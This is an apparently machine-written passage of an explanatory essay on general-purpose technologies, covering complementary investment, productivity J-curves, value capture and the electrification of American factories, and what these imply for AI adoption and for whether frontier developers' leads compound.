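# Complementary resources and the spread of general-purpose technologies: what steam, electricity and computers imply for frontier AI

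## Background: using a technology, developing it, and what it means for an advantage to compound

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes its users better at inventing things. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Each required substantial reorganization before it produced its full benefits. According to Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required rebuilding production lines, and computers required changing how firms ran their administration.

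Artificial intelligence may be the next general-purpose technology after steam, electricity and computers. People often use the history of these technologies to explain both what lets firms and countries use such a technology well and what lets a few developers stay ahead in making it. The two explanations may differ, and most of the historical evidence is about use.

### Three tests for a general-purpose technology

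In *General Purpose Technologies*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the term and gave three tests for it. The first is wide use, meaning that the technology performs a generic function that much of the economy can use. The steam engine's function was continuous rotary motion. How widely this could be used was far from obvious in advance, because sewing, polishing and cutting were done by hand and hardly looked like work for a turning shaft.

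A technology passes the second test if it keeps getting better or cheaper at its generic function. Computer memory is an extreme case. A kilobit cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent two decades later. Falling prices also widened the range of uses. Replacing the gears in a clock with a chain of digital circuits uses components wastefully, but this doesn't matter once the components cost almost nothing.

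The last test is whether the technology spurs its users to innovate, and electricity is the clearest example. A steam-driven factory carried power from a central engine along shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Small electric motors let owners put each machine where the work needed it. Motors went from under 5% of installed horsepower in US manufacturing around 1900 to over 80% by 1930, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that the gains went far beyond cheaper power because factories could reorganise the whole flow of work. Similarly, banks that adopted mainframe computers wrote their own transaction software and changed their procedures to suit it. Kishtainy gives the contrasting example of a better bread oven, which only makes bakers more effective. Users' inventions also make it more profitable to improve the core technology, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg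 formally model this feedback loop as a coordination problem.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, apply the same tests to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, and find "suggestive evidence" that it passes. Improvement is the easiest test to show. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 performed 0.3 trillion calculations per second and a $299 one from 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of nearly 60.

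AI use is broad but often shallow. In late 2025, half of US workers told Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only 13% said they used it daily. Adoption figures don't measure this intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology once they have it. They also depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau, using a representative sample of firms, found that about 17% used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents are mostly from large corporations, had reported 88% a few months earlier. Whether AI spurs its users to innovate is the least settled of the three. Many of the examples that Baily and colleagues give, such as chat interfaces and coding assistants, come from AI and software companies. Fewer come from factories and hospitals, which would correspond to the rebuilt workshops of the 1920s.

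### Complementary resources

A resource such as capital, skills, infrastructure or organisation is complementary to a technology if each raises the return to the other. Ennen and Richter's *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, traces this formulation to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts.

For example, suppose a workshop can buy a machine, train its staff, or do both. The machine alone would add $2,000 to yearly output, and training alone would add $1,000. Doing both would add $6,000, which is more than the $3,000 sum of the separate gains. The machine therefore adds $5,000 if the staff are trained but $2,000 if they are not, and training adds $4,000 with the machine but $1,000 without it.

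Now suppose the machine costs 3 a year and the training costs 2. Neither is profitable on its own, but together they cost 5 and bring in 6. An owner who tries the machine first and sends it back because it loses money has calculated correctly, but misses the profit of 1 from buying both.

In the same example, the difference between workshops with both resources and workshops with neither is 6, of which the machine by itself accounts for 2. A researcher who compared only these two groups could wrongly credit the machine with the whole difference. Identifying a complement requires data on firms with each resource separately as well as firms with both, and such data are hard to get. Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011) assembled some for 253 firms in *The Extroverted Firm*. They found evidence that computers bring higher returns in firms that keep a close watch on customers, rivals and other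 outside conditions, especially if those firms also let lower-level staff make decisions.

Resources can complement each other much more strongly than they do in the workshop. In a data center, for example, AI chips and the electricity supply each produce nothing without the other.

### Using a technology and developing it

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat the sector that makes a general-purpose technology as separate from the sectors that apply it. A cotton mill could profit from steam even if no one there knew how to build an engine. The mill's needs were different from an engine builder's: a suitable building, workers who could mind the machines, coal, and a manager willing to change the routine.

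Most of the historical record covers factories, regions and nations that adopted a technology early or late. Much less of it covers whether the leading maker of engines or motors kept its lead. If a skilled workforce helped a country profit from electricity, that is a reason to expect skills to help countries profit from AI, but not to expect the company with the most chips today to still have the best model in five years.

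The distinction also matters for comparing countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes American companies as aiming for artificial general intelligence and China as caring more about practical applications and spreading AI through its economy. This is a commentator's generalisation, and Gul also counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models. But a country could trail in developing AI and lead in using it, or the reverse, and a single ranking of "who is winning" would hide the difference.

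Using AI can contribute to developing it. Customers' payments help finance the next model, and AI companies use AI in their own research. Baily and colleagues make a broader point when they suggest that generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research itself cheaper. If this effect is strong enough, being good at using AI becomes a way to stay ahead in developing it.

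### Persistence, compounding and catch-up

A leader's advantage over a competing follower persists if it lasts without growing. It compounds if being ahead produces further advantage, so that the gap between them grows. Catch-up means that the gap shrinks. A growing gap alone does not show that an advantage compounds, because the gap can also grow for other reasons, such as the leader having a lucky year or the follower losing its chip supplier.

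Even the sizes are less simple than they look. Suppose the follower always stands exactly where the leader stood a year before. Three different rates of progress then give these results over three years:

| Rate of progress | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 each year | 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 2, 1.5, 1.33 | 1 year |
| Doubles each year | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 40 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 year |
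| Speeds up each year | 20, 60, 240 | 10, 20, 60 | 10, 40, 180 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 year |

The leader stays ahead by the same amount of time in all three rows. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's shrinks in the top row, stays constant in the middle row and grows in the bottom row. The absolute gap stays constant in the top row and widens in the other two. Whether the leader is pulling away can therefore depend on which measure is used.

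The right measure depends on what it is for. A customer choosing between two models cares how much better one is now, while a government preparing for a dangerous capability to become common cares about the time lag. Ratios work well for chips and dollars, for which zero means none, but poorly for test scores, because an index's designers usually choose its zero point. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports scores of 368 for the best proprietary model and 337 for the best freely downloadable one, a gap that can be expressed as 31 points, 9%, or 93 days. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October, the gap between those two kinds of model went from 3 points to 12.

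### How developers make and deliver a frontier model

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types.

Production starts with chips. Training consists of a vast number of simple calculations that can run in parallel, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. The developer houses thousands of GPUs in data centres, which need a large and steady supply of power. Researchers design the model and the training procedure, and the developer gathers the data, mostly text. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes.

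For some years the main way to get a better model was to make all of this bigger. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to as many as 175 billion in 2020. According to Baily and colleagues, returns to size had begun to diminish by 2022, and researchers put more effort into the stages after pre-training. One of these is fine-tuning, which trains the model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. Adding data also has diminishing returns. More text helps only if it carries more information, and social media posts carry less than encyclopaedias and scientific articles.

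The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model for customers. The developer pays for training before the first sale, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers it gets. Inference uses chips and electricity for every request. It also affects how capable the model is, because a model can do more calculation on a hard question. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, at 35 on its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and at 58 on its highest, which cost $10.04. A developer short of chips may therefore have to choose between training its next model and serving the present one well.

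Most leading developers keep their models' trained parameters private and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A firm that runs one can use a strong model without paying to train it, though it still needs hardware. That hardware can be modest. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

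Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It works even when the stronger model's parameters are secret, as long as one can query the model and collect its answers. Developers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and a competitor can use it to catch up. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached frontier-level performance with its R1 model at a fraction of the cost of comparable models, and Baily and colleagues list distillation among the techniques behind it.

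In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tasks. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

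### Why the kinds of evidence need separate treatment

No single kind of evidence covers both questions, and each has its own weakness. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a lead would grow, but not whether those conditions hold. Case histories trace how a resource was used in a particular factory or country, but historians tend to choose cases where something notable happened. Regional and national statistics also include the cases where nothing notable happened, so they can show whether early adopters stayed ahead, though seldom why. Company studies are closest to the workshop example, because some firms have the machine, some have the training and some have both.

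Nearly all of that evidence is about use, and the evidence on developers is more recent. Spending figures show what AI companies believe they need, which may be wrong. Test scores show how long a rival takes to match a model, but a short lag could come from the rival's own chips, hired researchers, published ideas or distillation. Research trials can measure how much AI speeds up particular AI research tasks, but estimating how that speed-up would affect a lead over several years requires a growth model. Anyone who thinks that an advantage in chips compounds needs several of these kinds of evidence to show that the leader has more chips, that those chips led to a better model, and that the better model then made it easier to get the next batch of chips or do without it.

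## Economic theory: why a new technology waits for other investments

A workshop owner who needs both a new machine and trained staff can pay for both. With a general-purpose technology, different firms usually make the two investments. A chip maker decides how good its next chip will be, while a car maker decides how much to spend on redesigning its engine controls around that chip. Each investment earns more if the other firm invests too, but neither firm controls the other's budget.

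### Why both sides invest too little

In the simplest model in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, one producer of the technology chooses its quality, z, and each user sector chooses the level of its own technology, T. Each pays for its own research. They all choose once, at the same time, and trade at arm's length without any agreement about research. The essential assumption is that a higher z raises what a user gains from each further step in T, or ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, where π is the user's return before research costs.

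Some made-up numbers show what follows. Suppose a chip maker and a computer maker together create value of 3z + 3T + zT, in millions of dollars. The last term is the complementarity. Research costs the chip maker z² and the computer maker T², and they split the value equally. (In the original model, the price of the chip does the splitting.)

A single owner of both businesses would choose z = 3 and T = 3, which creates 27 of value at a cost of 18, for a net gain of 9. Two separate firms would not keep to these levels, because the chip maker bears the whole cost of a better chip and receives half the benefit. Even if T is 3, its best choice is to cut z to 1.5. With a worse chip, the computer maker cuts T to about 1.1. That makes a good chip even less valuable, so the chip maker cuts z again, to about 1.03. The cuts converge on z = 1 and T = 1, where the net gain is 5.

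An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who has no part in making it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this one vertical because it runs up and down the supply chain. Changing the chip's price doesn't remove it. If the computer maker keeps all the value, it has the right incentive to innovate, but the chip maker earns nothing from quality and leaves z at zero, so the net gain falls to 2.25. If the chip maker keeps all the value, the result is the same with the roles reversed. A monopolist's high price is therefore only part of the problem, because a chip sold at the cost of making it would bring in nothing to pay for the research.

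The other externality is horizontal, between users. Suppose a car maker starts buying the chip on the same terms as the computer maker. The chip maker now earns from two customers and raises z from 1 to about 2.1. The computer maker's profit nearly doubles, from 2.5 to 4.9, although it may never have dealt with the car maker. Each user gains when the others adopt the technology and innovate more, but none counts the others' gains when it sets its own budget.

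A single very demanding customer can partly make up for this. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components far more advanced than the industry could then make, and it took on some of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Two large private buyers, AT&T's Bell telephone system and the computer maker IBM, also pushed microelectronics forward. Other industries could then use the improved components.

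Firms acting separately generally choose a lower z and a lower T than would be best for society, and fewer sectors use the technology. The model often has several possible outcomes, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use the best one, so the comparison favors the market. However, their proof assumes that the producer's reward for a small improvement in quality never exceeds its total value to users, which they consider plausible but don't derive.

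That explains the "too little" in their phrase "too little, too late". The "too late" comes from a second model, in which the producer and the users take turns. A computer maker that knows when Intel's next processor is due, and roughly how fast it will be, can do part of its design work early, but the rest has to wait until its engineers have the chip. The less each side can foresee of the other's plans, the smaller each step and the lower the level at which progress stops.

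Together, z and T also show a kind of increasing returns. In the example, raising z alone from 1 to 2 adds 4 to the value created, and so does raising T alone, but raising both adds 9, which more than doubles the value from 7 to 16. Research costs rise faster still, from 2 to 8, which keeps growth from accelerating without limit.

These increasing returns are a property of the technology and its users together. The model has only one producer, so that producer has no rivals to pull ahead of. If computer makers learn to write software for a standard chip, they raise demand for every company that can make that chip. The leading producer can therefore lose its lead even when the technology has increasing returns.

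### Why output can stall first

A firm that wants to use a new technology may have to wait until compatible inputs exist. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) models this wait across a whole economy. When a better technology arrives, producers can't use it without those inputs, just as a computer is no use without software. Some people leave production to develop the inputs, while everyone else continues with the old technology. During this first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up in the second phase, when enough inputs exist for producers to switch. A later technology then starts the cycle again.

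For example, suppose a factory makes 100 units a day with the old technology, and the new one would make 20 units for each compatible component on the market. With three components, the new technology would make only 60 units, so the owner keeps the old one. With five, it would only match the old technology's output. The sixth component raises the new technology's output to 120, and the owner switches. All six components were necessary for the switch, but the first five left the factory's output unchanged, so anyone judging them by that output would have considered them a waste of money.

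In a real economy, sectors would switch at different times. Helpman and Trajtenberg model this in a later paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), where sectors adopt one after another. The result is a series of smaller two-phase cycles that ends in a spell of sustained growth. National figures in such an economy would combine sectors still building complements with sectors already benefiting from them, so a slump could be hard to see even while the mechanism was operating.

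### How the accounts produce a J-curve

During the stall in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, the economy actually makes fewer goods. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds that the accounts overstate the stall and later overstate the recovery, because they mostly omit intangible capital. This consists of productive assets that cost money to build, such as redesigned processes and trained staff.

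A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns 10 of them to redesign its process around a new technology. When they finish, the 10 return to production, and the 100 workers together make 110 units a year.

| Stage | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Output in the accounts | Output if the redesign counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
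| During | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

During the redesign, the accounts show the same 100 workers producing 10% less, because 10 of them are developing the new process and the accounts don't count that work as output. Afterwards, the accounts show the same workers producing 10% more than at the start, but they show no investment to explain the gain because no one recorded the new process as an asset.

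The cost of the redesign determines how much of the later gain is a real improvement. Suppose the redesign took ten years, so that the firm gave up 100 units in all and has earned 10 more a year since, a return of 10%. If an ordinary machine costing 100 units would also have returned 10%, the firm did no better than if it had bought the machine, and its total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including capital) has not changed. The accounts would still show this measure falling by 10% and later rising above its old level.

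Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive how far measured productivity growth falls short of true growth across a whole economy. In the simplest case, with one type of capital, the shortfall is the product of three things: the hidden investment that comes with each dollar of visible investment, visible investment as a share of output, and the growth rate of visible investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. If every dollar invested in computers comes with two dollars of hidden investment, computer investment is 2% of output, and that investment grows by 30% a year while the stock of computers grows by 10%, then measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

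The last factor determines the curve's shape. Early on, investment grows faster than the stock, and the statistics understate productivity growth. Once investment slows and grows less quickly than the stock, they overstate it. If the two growth rates settle at the same level, the error disappears, even if firms are still spending heavily on unrecorded investments.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether AI could explain the slow growth of the US economy, which averaged 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, against 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. In an economy of $19.5 trillion, the difference comes to $107 billion a year. Companies' visible investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so to account for that gap, each visible dollar would have needed between $2.7 and $4.1 of hidden investment alongside it. They considered this plausible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending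 was much smaller. They calculated how much hidden investment would be needed to explain the slowdown, but did not measure how much there was.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did try to measure intangible assets for older technologies, using stock prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect assets missing from its books. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they found that adjusting for intangibles linked to computer hardware and software put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But investors also pay more for a company that has a monopoly, or one they are too optimistic about, and the method would count either premium as hidden capital.

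### A J-curve model of AI

*Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, applies the mechanism to AI. In its model, a new technology raises the highest productivity that firms could reach, but they get little of this gain until they have built the intangible capital to go with it. To build that capital, firms move workers and equipment out of making goods. Measured productivity falls because firms produce fewer goods while the statistics still count those workers and equipment as inputs.

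If the frontier rises permanently by 1%, investment in intangible capital jumps by about 7% and measured productivity falls by about 0.4%. Hours worked rise by 1.4%, workers earn and spend more, and inflation rises because demand grows before the productivity gains arrive. If the central bank fights the inflation hard, hours rise by only 0.6%, but firms end up with nearly the same stock of intangible capital. Higher interest rates do little to deter this investment because the new technology is almost useless without it.

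The J-curve in the model comes from slow adoption and the strong complementarity that Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan chose between the technology and intangible capital, so the dip is not independent evidence of an AI J-curve. They estimated much of the rest of the model on US data from 1984 to 2019, before the current AI boom. Their results are best read as showing what would happen to prices and jobs in the meantime if AI needed this much reorganisation.

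Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan report that US output per hour has grown by 2.85% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 2.15% over the past ten years. But total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, has grown by 1.16%, close to its ten-year average of 1.11%. They call heavy AI investment without a rise in productivity consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but it is just as consistent with AI having done little for productivity so far.

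Their evidence from bank loans has a similar limit. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose more. This fits the prediction that investment holds up when borrowing becomes more expensive. But these borrowers are in industries such as computing hardware and digital services, while the model is about firms that have to reorganise to use AI.

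Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also simulate a bubble. Firms hear that the frontier will jump in a year and start building intangible capital, but the jump never comes. They then have more of this capital than they can use, so they cut investment, and output falls below where it would have been without the news. Until the expected date of the jump, they build for the same reason as firms in an economy where the news is true.

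### What would count against a J-curve

A J-curve can be used to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. A fall can be attributed to investment, flat productivity to hidden investment cancelling out early gains, and a failure to rise after ten years to gains that are still to come. The historical delays that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite leave plenty of room for such explanations. The computer age was about two decades old when the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that it was missing from the productivity statistics. Electrification took a generation to raise productivity in factories, and wages in industrialising Britain stagnated for half a century. Someone who allows AI the longest of these delays could go on explaining away weak productivity into the 2070s.

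Theory doesn't narrow the range of possible delays and dips, so their length and depth have to be estimated from data. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's results depend mainly on whether certain effects are positive or negative, and hardly on how large they are. Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated their economy over a wide range of parameters, which gives many possible paths rather than one forecast. Such models do show that a delay can be a reasonable response to missing complements, but only if the technology is worth much less without them. The accounts exaggerate the dip only if statisticians also fail to count those complements.

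As a matter of accounting, moving workers to a task whose output no one records will almost certainly lower recorded output per worker, whether or not the task is useful. The further claim that this explains a particular slump, and that a rise will follow, could be wrong in several ways.

First, the J-curve explanation requires that firms are making hidden investments, and that these are large enough to account for the missing output. Firms that are redesigning their operations have staff on the project, training bills and contracts with software consultants. If companies buy AI subscriptions, change nothing else and see no gain, the J-curve doesn't explain their result. Nor does it explain a shortfall across the whole economy if the hidden investment turns out to be a tenth of the missing output.

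Firms that finished reorganising should also pull ahead of similar firms that never started, and should do so before the national figures improve. If they stopped investing years ago and are still level with the others, the investment failed. This can be checked by comparing companies, but not from national statistics. A forecaster can also state in advance how long the dip should last for a given kind of firm, and accept being wrong if it lasts longer. Without that limit, a continuing dip is consistent with both a J-curve and a bubble, however long it lasts.

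### Who keeps the profit

Even if the complements arrive and productivity rises, the company that invented the technology may earn very little from it. The economist David Teece explained why in a 1986 paper, and a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, uses the CT scanner as its main example. The British company EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. It was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, and they needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Rivals could also take a scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. EMI had lost the lead by 1978, and another company had to rescue it in 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

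EMI's invention was easy to copy, and selling it required specialised assets that others already owned. Both conditions weakened EMI's bargaining position. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year, but only to a company with access to a certain sales network. If five companies can make the product and only one network can sell it, the companies bid against each other for access until the network's owner takes nearly all of the $100 million. If only one company can make the product and five networks can sell it, the inventor takes nearly everything. A company has this power when it controls a bottleneck, something both necessary and in short supply. The standard equipment in a running-shoe factory gives its owners no such power, because anyone can rent it.

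*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) argues that inventors of widely useful technologies find it especially hard to capture the benefits. No company can own the complements in every industry that might use its invention, so it has to license or sell to firms that own them. In 1959, the British glass maker Pilkington introduced a process that cut the cost of making plate glass by about 75% by 1974. It couldn't build factories all over the world, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers.

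The developer of an AI model is in the inventor's position, and its profits depend on how soon customers can get something nearly as good elsewhere. By Raschka's measure, the best freely downloadable model was about three months behind the best proprietary one, and distillation makes copying easier. During those months, a developer can charge a lot for work that needs the best model, but several models can do routine work, so the price of that work tends to fall towards the cost of running them.

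A chip maker is better placed as long as every developer needs its chips and few companies can make them, because developers then bid against each other for the same supply. It loses that advantage if other manufacturers catch up or developers design their own chips.

A cloud provider, which rents out computing in its data centres, is harder to classify. Its data centres can run any company's model, so it doesn't depend on one developer, but its customers can also move to another provider. It earns unusually high profits only while sites with enough chips and power are scarce, and new construction would end that scarcity.

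Suppose a bank has good records, staff who know how to use AI, and customers who trust it. If the bank can choose among several similar models, no developer can charge enough to take much of its gain. But if other banks buy the same models and have equally good records and staff, competition will force the bank to pass most of its savings on to customers through lower fees. The bank keeps the gain only to the extent that its rivals can't match its records, staff and customer trust.

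A developer's lead compounds only if the developer keeps enough revenue from one model to fund the next, and a supplier that controls a bottleneck can take much of that revenue. A developer can protect itself by owning the bottleneck, or by signing long contracts for chips and power before its rivals do. Its rivals then face the shortage, which helps preserve the lead. But Teece also points out that bottlenecks are hard to identify and that they change. A developer that commits billions to securing a scarce asset may find a few years later that the asset is plentiful and something else is scarce.

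## Case histories: electric factories and the rise of industrial nations

American manufacturers took about 45 years to go from their first electric motors to running most of their machinery on them. Engineers debated each step in trade journals and at technical meetings. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used their accounts to reconstruct what factory owners changed, in what order, and what benefits they thought they would get.

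### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal line shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those down to the rows of machines. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, and the workers who ran the machines usually also had to fill the oilers and align the belts.

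The first owners to buy large motors mostly used them to turn existing shafts. At Taftville, Connecticut, the Ponemah textile mill put its motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafting. This required very little change to the factory but left all the faults of the shafting in place. The main benefit was that the mill could use power from a dam upriver. Small workshops also saved fuel, because small steam engines were inefficient, but in large factories steam generally remained cheaper. According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993), electricity could hardly compete on energy costs wherever steam was already established. Early supporters of the motor hoped instead that it would revive small craft shops.

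In 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out that electricity could also distribute power inside the factory. He recommended what became known as group drive, in which each group of machines has its own motor and a fairly short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 shops, and the shafts in one shop could stay idle while another shop was working. To make full use of group drive, owners had to sort their machines into departments, and some put up new buildings. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been hard to power with belts from a central shaft.

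Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Devine considers the indirect benefits at least as important. A breakdown stopped one shop instead of the whole plant, and insurers charged less because the floors no longer had belt holes through which a fire could spread.

Even before 1900, a few manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. A factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity this way as with shared motors. The machines in a group rarely all worked at full power together, so a shared motor only had to meet their average demand plus a margin, while a separate motor had to meet its machine's peak. Owners recovered some of the extra cost because roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, but unit drive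 usually still cost somewhat more to install.

The main benefit of unit drive, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also stress, was that owners could arrange their machines to suit the flow of work. With no belts overhead, they could run cranes to any part of the floor and put lights where needed. Machines held a steadier speed because belts no longer slipped, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging any shafts.

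In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers that had switched to electric motors. Output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had chosen to switch and to report on it, so the average factory may have gained less. But even a 10% rise in output would have been worth far more than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

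Motors spread through American factories well before productivity took off, as Devine's figures show:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive capacity | Output per man-hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Devine puts the growth of output per man-hour at 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after. The later figure is an average over several decades, and in the 1920s alone the index in the table grew by 5.6% a year. Growth did not visibly accelerate as electric motors went from almost none to half of all capacity, but it surged as they went from half to three-quarters.

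Devine explains the surge by arguing that unit drive became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War. No one had collected figures on which factories used which kind of drive, so he inferred the date from technical debates, machine tool design and the growth of the power supply. If unit drive had spread ten years earlier, it would be harder to credit it with the surge.

### Why owners waited

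The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared it with the slow start of computers. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports its main figures. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Electric lighting did not reach half of homes, and motors did not supply half of factory drive, until the 1920s, although on Devine's figures motors already supplied just over half of factory drive in 1919.

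David blamed the slow electrification of factories mainly on old plants that still worked. Suppose a new electric factory costs $70,000 a year to run and $30,000 a year to pay for, while a new steam factory costs $90,000 to run and $25,000 to pay for. Someone starting a business will choose electricity and save $15,000 a year. But an owner who already has a steam factory has paid for it and could recover little by selling the shafting. This owner will keep using steam, because running the old factory costs $90,000 a year and switching would cost $100,000.

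If many owners are in that position, the new technology spreads only as fast as old plants wear out or firms build new ones. Power companies found it easier to sell to firms that were building new plants than to firms that already generated their own electricity. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start. But a shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

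Factory machines also had to change. Toolmakers had always designed lathes and drills to run from a belt, and in 1901 some of these machines worked hardly any better with their own motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products. A textbook published in 1928 still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

People who knew how to plan an electric factory were also scarce at first. The principles were clear early on, but David noted that engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places. This work gradually produced experienced factory architects and electrical engineers. Because their knowledge came largely from building electric factories, the first builders had little of it. Some power companies helped, including Detroit Edison, which in 1905 offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and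 installation free of charge.

### How power became cheap, and who paid for it

A power station has to be large enough for its busiest hour. The first stations mainly sold electric light, so they were busy in the evening and had spare capacity during the day. Suppose a station's equipment costs $100 a day whether or not it runs, and the station sells 100 units each evening. The equipment cost is $1 per unit. If factories buy another 100 units in the daytime, it falls to 50 cents. This is why Edison's company encouraged the use of motors in the 1880s.

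Two technical changes made large stations much cheaper than small ones. Alternating current made it economical to send power over long distances, so one station could serve a wider area. The steam turbine cost less per unit of capacity than the steam engine, and its cost fell faster with size. But a giant turbine saves money only if enough customers buy its output, and many customers would buy only if the price fell. Samuel Insull, president of Commonwealth Edison, dealt with this by merging small utilities and their customers into one large system. Detroit Edison's free engineering was another way to build demand.

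The large systems also needed investors and rules that let them grow. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that state governments largely replaced towns and cities as the regulators of power companies. This change made it easier to attract investment to holding companies, which controlled regional networks under central management. A network that crosses dozens of town boundaries is easier to finance if its owners don't have to negotiate rates with every town. Large central plants and wider networks made generation more efficient, and from about 1914 to 1917 the price of electricity fell substantially relative to other prices.

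In Britain, many small companies supplied electricity, and large regional networks came late. In 1926, Parliament set up a public body, the Central Electricity Board, to develop a national grid, most of which was in place by 1933. The American network grew through private holding companies instead, so cheap power did not depend on a particular way of financing it.

Factories that could afford a generator did not have to wait for the grid. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, total motor capacity in American factories grew from about half a million horsepower in 1899 to 4.6 million in 1909, when factories generated their own power for 64% of it. By 1919, 57% of capacity ran on purchased electricity. The utilities mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a power plant and had been renting power from someone else's drive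 shaft along with their floor space.

### Other causes of the surge in the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all of them, and electrification was one. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this correlation strengthened during the decade.

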